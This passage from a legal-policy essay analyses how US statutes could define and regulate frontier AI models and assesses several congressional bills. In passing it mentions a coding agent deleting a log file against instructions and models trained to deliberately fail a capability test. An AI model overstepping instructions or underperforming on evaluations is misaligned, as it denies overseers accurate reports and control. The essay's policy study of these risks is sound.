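Under a designation scheme, an agency tests a model and notifies the developer that the law covers it. The developer's duties begin only after that notice. This nearly eliminates the fair notice problem but does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A statute can reduce that risk by requiring the agency to designate every model that meets the threshold and to publish its reasons.

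The agency also needs enough staff to test the models the law covers. If each model took six weeks to test and the agency had two teams, it could test about 17 models a year. If developers released 40, more than half would escape the law, regardless of their capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under that proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement's force would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models on time.

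### Knowledge, advice and safe harbors

As *NetChoice* showed, a knowledge requirement helps only if it refers to something definite. A ban on "knowingly releasing a designated model" does, because the developer has received a letter designating the model. A law that instead requires knowledge of the capability itself would also reward developers for not testing their models, so it needs a separate duty to test.

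Advisory opinions let a company ask whether its plans are legal before it acts. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, the attorney general has 30 days to answer such a question. A favorable answer creates a presumption that the conduct is legal. An AI law could go further and protect any developer that relied on the answer in good faith, even if a court later rejected the agency's reading of the statute. But a developer that asks before training can only describe the model it expects, so the answer may not apply to the model it actually trains.

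A safe harbor is a set of conditions that guarantees compliance, and a rule can pair one with a vague standard. Under federal medical privacy rules, for example, a hospital may share patient data if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". It may also share the data if it removes 18 listed types of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, and doesn't actually know that what remains could identify someone.

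An AI law could similarly prohibit releasing a model that "materially increases" the risk of an attack, but exempt any model that scores below 30 percent on a named test. Naming a test is less risky in an exemption than in a trigger, because if models improve until they all score above 30 percent, the general standard still applies to them. The greater danger is that a developer will train a capable model to fail the test, so the law should deny the exemption to anyone who knows that the score is misleading.

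### A fallback definition

Many statutes have a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually presume severability for federal laws even without a clause. Severability is not much use if the part struck down is a definition, because every duty that uses the defined term then loses its meaning. Drafters can include a fallback definition to replace the one struck down.

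A 1985 budget law let the Comptroller General determine automatic spending cuts, but Congress included a fallback in case the courts struck down that power. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not have it. The fallback then took effect, which meant Congress itself had to vote on the cuts. A drawback of including a fallback is that judges may strike down the main provision more readily if they know that something will replace it.

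| Device | Vagueness | Nondelegation | *Loper Bright* | Major questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to define a term | Helps once the agency acts | Adds risk | Helps most | Helps with the definition, not with heavy duties | Delay |
| Narrow purpose and listed factors | Helps a little | Helps most | Guides the court, but also limits the agency | Helps a little | New dangers need a new law |
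| Provisional number | Helps with the trigger | Helps a little | Leaves little to interpret | No effect | May become permanent |
| Designation of a named model | Helps most with notice, less with arbitrary enforcement | No effect | No effect | No effect | Agency must find and test each model |
| Knowledge requirement | Helps if the fact is definite | No effect | No effect | No effect | May discourage testing |
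| Advisory opinions and safe harbors | Helps those who use them | No effect | Can protect companies that relied on the agency | No effect | Staff time and gaming |
| Fallback definition | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | May make judges bolder |

### A model clause

A federal clause that combines these devices could be quite short:

1. The purpose of this section is to prevent attacks with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could kill more than 50 people.
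2. The Secretary of Commerce shall designate every AI model that substantially increases the ability of untrained people to carry out such an attack. The Secretary shall define "substantially increases" and "untrained people" by regulation, and shall name the test, the comparison group and the score.
3. Before setting the score, the Secretary must find that the test is reliable and that models above the score give help that people cannot get from public sources. The Secretary must also weigh what the public would lose if those models were restricted.
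4. Until the regulation takes effect, the Secretary shall designate every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
5. Starting 30 days after the Secretary notifies a developer of a designation, the developer may not release the model without the safeguards that the regulations require.
6. A developer that knowingly violates paragraph 5 is liable for up to $10 million.
7. The Secretary must answer within 30 days if a developer asks whether a planned model would qualify. A developer that disclosed the relevant facts is not liable for relying on the answer.
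8. If a court sets aside the definition, paragraph 4 applies until the Secretary adopts a new one.

A vagueness challenge to this trigger would almost certainly fail. No one can owe a penalty before receiving a letter that names the model, and "substantially" is an instruction to the Secretary, not to developers. The safeguards are more open to challenge, because developers would have to guess what the regulations mean if they require only "appropriate security". Until the Secretary writes some safeguards, the developer of a model designated under paragraph 4 has nothing to comply with.

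The generous notice also means that a developer could release its model before the Secretary finishes testing it, and if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The clause doesn't give the Secretary access to unreleased models either. Congress could require large developers to submit models for testing and wait for the result before releasing them, but that would bring the clause much closer to licensing.

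The clause would easily pass the current nondelegation test. Justice Gorsuch would probably object to paragraph 3, because deciding how much the public should give up for safety is a policy judgment. Congress could satisfy him by replacing "substantially increases" with "at least doubles", but then only Congress could change that figure.

Under *Loper Bright*, the Secretary would have discretion over the two terms in paragraph 2, but a court would still decide how broadly the Secretary could define them. It would probably accept a definition of "untrained people" that included someone with one college biology course, but it would reject one that included people with doctorates in virology.

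A major questions challenge would have little chance at first, because the clause openly restricts the release of models, but it could become stronger as AI improves. If the score stayed the same for five years, the clause might cover hundreds of small companies whose models match today's frontier models. Those companies could argue that Congress never meant to regulate a whole industry this way. A sentence requiring the Secretary to designate every model above the score, "however many there are", would weaken that argument considerably.

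### The proposals before Congress

Congress had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law by early December 2026, but it had several serious proposals. The oldest is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) published in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI says the two negotiated the draft for months.

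They then reworked its Commerce Department provisions into the FRONTIER Act (Capitol Releases, *What They're Saying*). They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and it went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act came out the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

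Bills expire at the end of the Congress that considers them, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their legislation in the next one.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a fifth proposal, which would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that they had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could assess the wording.

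| Proposal | Trigger | Who sets and updates it | Guidance for that choice | Main duties | Most promising challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue; fuller duties above $500 million | Congress | None needed | Framework, audits, incident reports | Vague incident definition |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Congress; an under secretary may raise the figures | Cover those who present catastrophic risk, and only those | Framework, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Undefined "loss of control"; loose meaning of "imminent" |
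| MONITOR Act (December) | Advanced AI models; sponsor's full definition not summarized here | Depends on that definition | Depends on that definition | Approval before release | Standard for granting approval |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Frontier models; November announcement gives no figure | Depends on the draft's definition | Depends on the draft's definition | Government testing, safety standards, limits on capability growth | Limits on capability growth |

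### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) fixes its compute and revenue thresholds in the statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions no agency power to change them, so the thresholds raise no delegation problem. The capability wording is again in the definition of "catastrophic risk", but the Act replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

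This is an improvement because it specifies what developers should compare the model's help with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the phrase and makes the comparison clearer by excluding information that people can find in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Under this wording, the comparison group in the earlier trial with novices could use the internet but not last year's chatbots. Developers could still disagree about whether the exclusion covers advice that combines ten public papers in a way nobody had published.

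The June draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much weaker. It includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, covers every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse. Developers would have to report each incident within 15 days or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act drops that item but keeps "loss of control of such model" without defining it or requiring any harm, so a coding agent that deletes a log file against instructions might qualify.

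The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports on new models and report incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an annual auditor. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed private evaluator as well. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

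A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill requires the official to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, considering algorithmic efficiency, cost and inflation. It also requires a review every two years and gives developers 180 days before any change takes effect.

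This power is nearly immune to a nondelegation suit by developers, because the official can only release companies from duties. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the bill would require the official to consider that finding but would not allow the official to lower the threshold to cover those models.

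This provision of the July text also has a drafting error. It expressly lets the Under Secretary raise the compute figure "specified in subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The drafters evidently meant paragraph 12, since *l* is the twelfth letter and the other references fit the same pattern. A court would probably correct the mistake.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The Under Secretary can define when a change to a model is "substantial" and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Unhelpfully, the bill gives no similar power to define "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control", so courts would settle those terms. This is more serious because fines can reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a 90-day disagreement about whether an event was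 reportable could cost a company $90 million. The bill also doesn't require the government to show that the company knew it was breaking the law.

Opponents might also challenge the official's appointment, an issue separate from the limits on capability wording. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it without Senate confirmation. The Constitution permits this only for officials whom someone else supervises closely enough.

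### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Private evaluators apply the vaguest standard in the FRONTIER Act. They must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model will produce $20 billion of benefits. One evaluator estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it causes 100,000 deaths, or 100 deaths on average. At $10 million per life, the expected cost is $1 billion, so the model passes. Another evaluator estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a million deaths, or 10,000 on average. The expected cost is then $100 billion, so the model fails. The bill doesn't specify how to estimate either number or how to value a life.

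The bill fines developers for not hiring an evaluator, denying access or failing to respond to a report, but not for failing the test, so a developer would have trouble raising a vagueness defense. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers this approach to "baking detailed technical standards into law" because evaluators can change their methods as the technology changes. But two evaluators may hold competing companies to very different standards.

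### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the best-drafted part of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order must name the model, describe the danger and state what would end the suspension. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make new findings to renew it.

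The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of proof. That goes further than *Ralls*, which guaranteed access only to unclassified evidence. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and only willful violations can lead to prison. Congress would have explicitly authorized the suspension, so a major questions challenge would be weak.

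The bill also addresses the informal pressure that critics see in the Trump administration's current approach. It makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt.

The word "imminent" is the main weakness. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a model that carries such a risk today presents an imminent one, even if no attack is likely for ten years. A court might avoid this result by giving "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring a finding that serious harm is likely within, say, 90 days.

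An order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the outputs of the named one. A developer might not know whether that includes a new model that got a fifth of its training data from the suspended model, so the order gives less clear notice than if it covered only the named model. The developer could also bring only constitutional claims in court until the Secretary issued a final order. If a company's product sells because it is new, a 45-day suspension may cause most of the harm before a judge hears the case.

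### The MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models need approval before release and independent organizations carry out the evaluations. A developer would know that the law prohibits releasing a covered model without approval, but would be unsure what it has to prove to get that approval.

Fair notice is therefore less of a problem than official discretion. A law that requires the regulator to approve "safe" models would let it approve one company's model and reject a similar one from a competitor. It would also let the regulator decide how much risk is acceptable, which would trouble Gorsuch far more than the current majority. Expressly authorizing licensing would avoid most objections under the major questions doctrine, unless the regulator could also decide which companies need a license and extended the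 requirement to hundreds of them.

The independent evaluators would raise a serious private nondelegation problem only if their verdict alone decided whether a company could release its model.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other provisions after 18 months.

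The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase is close to the "imminent hazard" standard the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby*, so the emergency power should be defensible if the statute also lists what the Secretary must find.

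It would be much harder to defend CAISI's power to require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Unlike every other threshold in these proposals, which applies to a model at a particular moment, this one applies to the difference between models over time. Measuring that difference requires a unit, and there is no agreed unit for capabilities.

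Suppose a bound limits growth to 50 percent a year. A company's old model scores 90 percent on a coding test and can usually finish tasks that take a person eight hours. Its new model scores 95 percent and can usually finish tasks that take a person 24 hours. The score has risen by less than 6 percent, the number of errors has halved, and the length of the tasks has tripled. The company has complied with the bound if growth is measured by test score, but has broken it if growth is measured by task length.

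The wording apparently lets companies write their own bounds, much as California lets them write their own thresholds. That would solve most of the fair notice problem, because each company could choose its own measure. But CAISI would have to decide whether each bound was strict enough. If one company promised to grow by no more than 20 percent a year and another no more than 300 percent, CAISI would need a reason in the statute to accept the first and reject the second.

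A developer can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so a bound on training could punish a company for a result it didn't foresee. A bound on use would be fairer, because the company could test the finished model and, if it had improved too much, wait before using it for further AI research. A bound on inputs such as computing power would be clearer still, but it would miss capability gains from better algorithms.

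Under current nondelegation law, courts would probably uphold the power if the statute gave it a definite goal. Congress could, for example, allow only the bounds needed to let evaluators finish testing one generation of models before companies start using the next. Without such a goal, CAISI would have to decide how fast a major industry should advance, with nothing to weigh against the lost benefits. Gorsuch would almost certainly consider that decision legislative, and some of the justices who upheld the telephone subsidy might agree.

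The hardest question is whether CAISI could set the rate at zero. Zero is mathematically a bound, but in practice it would stop the development of better AI. In *MCI Telecommunications v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement did not let the FCC abolish it for most long-distance carriers. A court could similarly hold that a power to limit growth does not include the power to end it. The major questions doctrine would support the same result, given how much money depends on the answer.

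Hashim and colleagues read a related power, to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", as in effect allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. That reading is easier to defend than one allowing a growth rate of zero, since research with no human involvement plainly lacks human oversight. Even so, Congress would be safer writing the ban into the statute than relying on a court to infer it.

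Congress could do the same for a pause. It could let CAISI set a bound of zero for up to 90 days after a written finding of specified dangers, with renewal only on new evidence, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. The bound would still lack a unit. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors but would not limit those systems. A few years of such measurements could give Congress a unit to put in the law, though companies may be growing too fast to wait that long.
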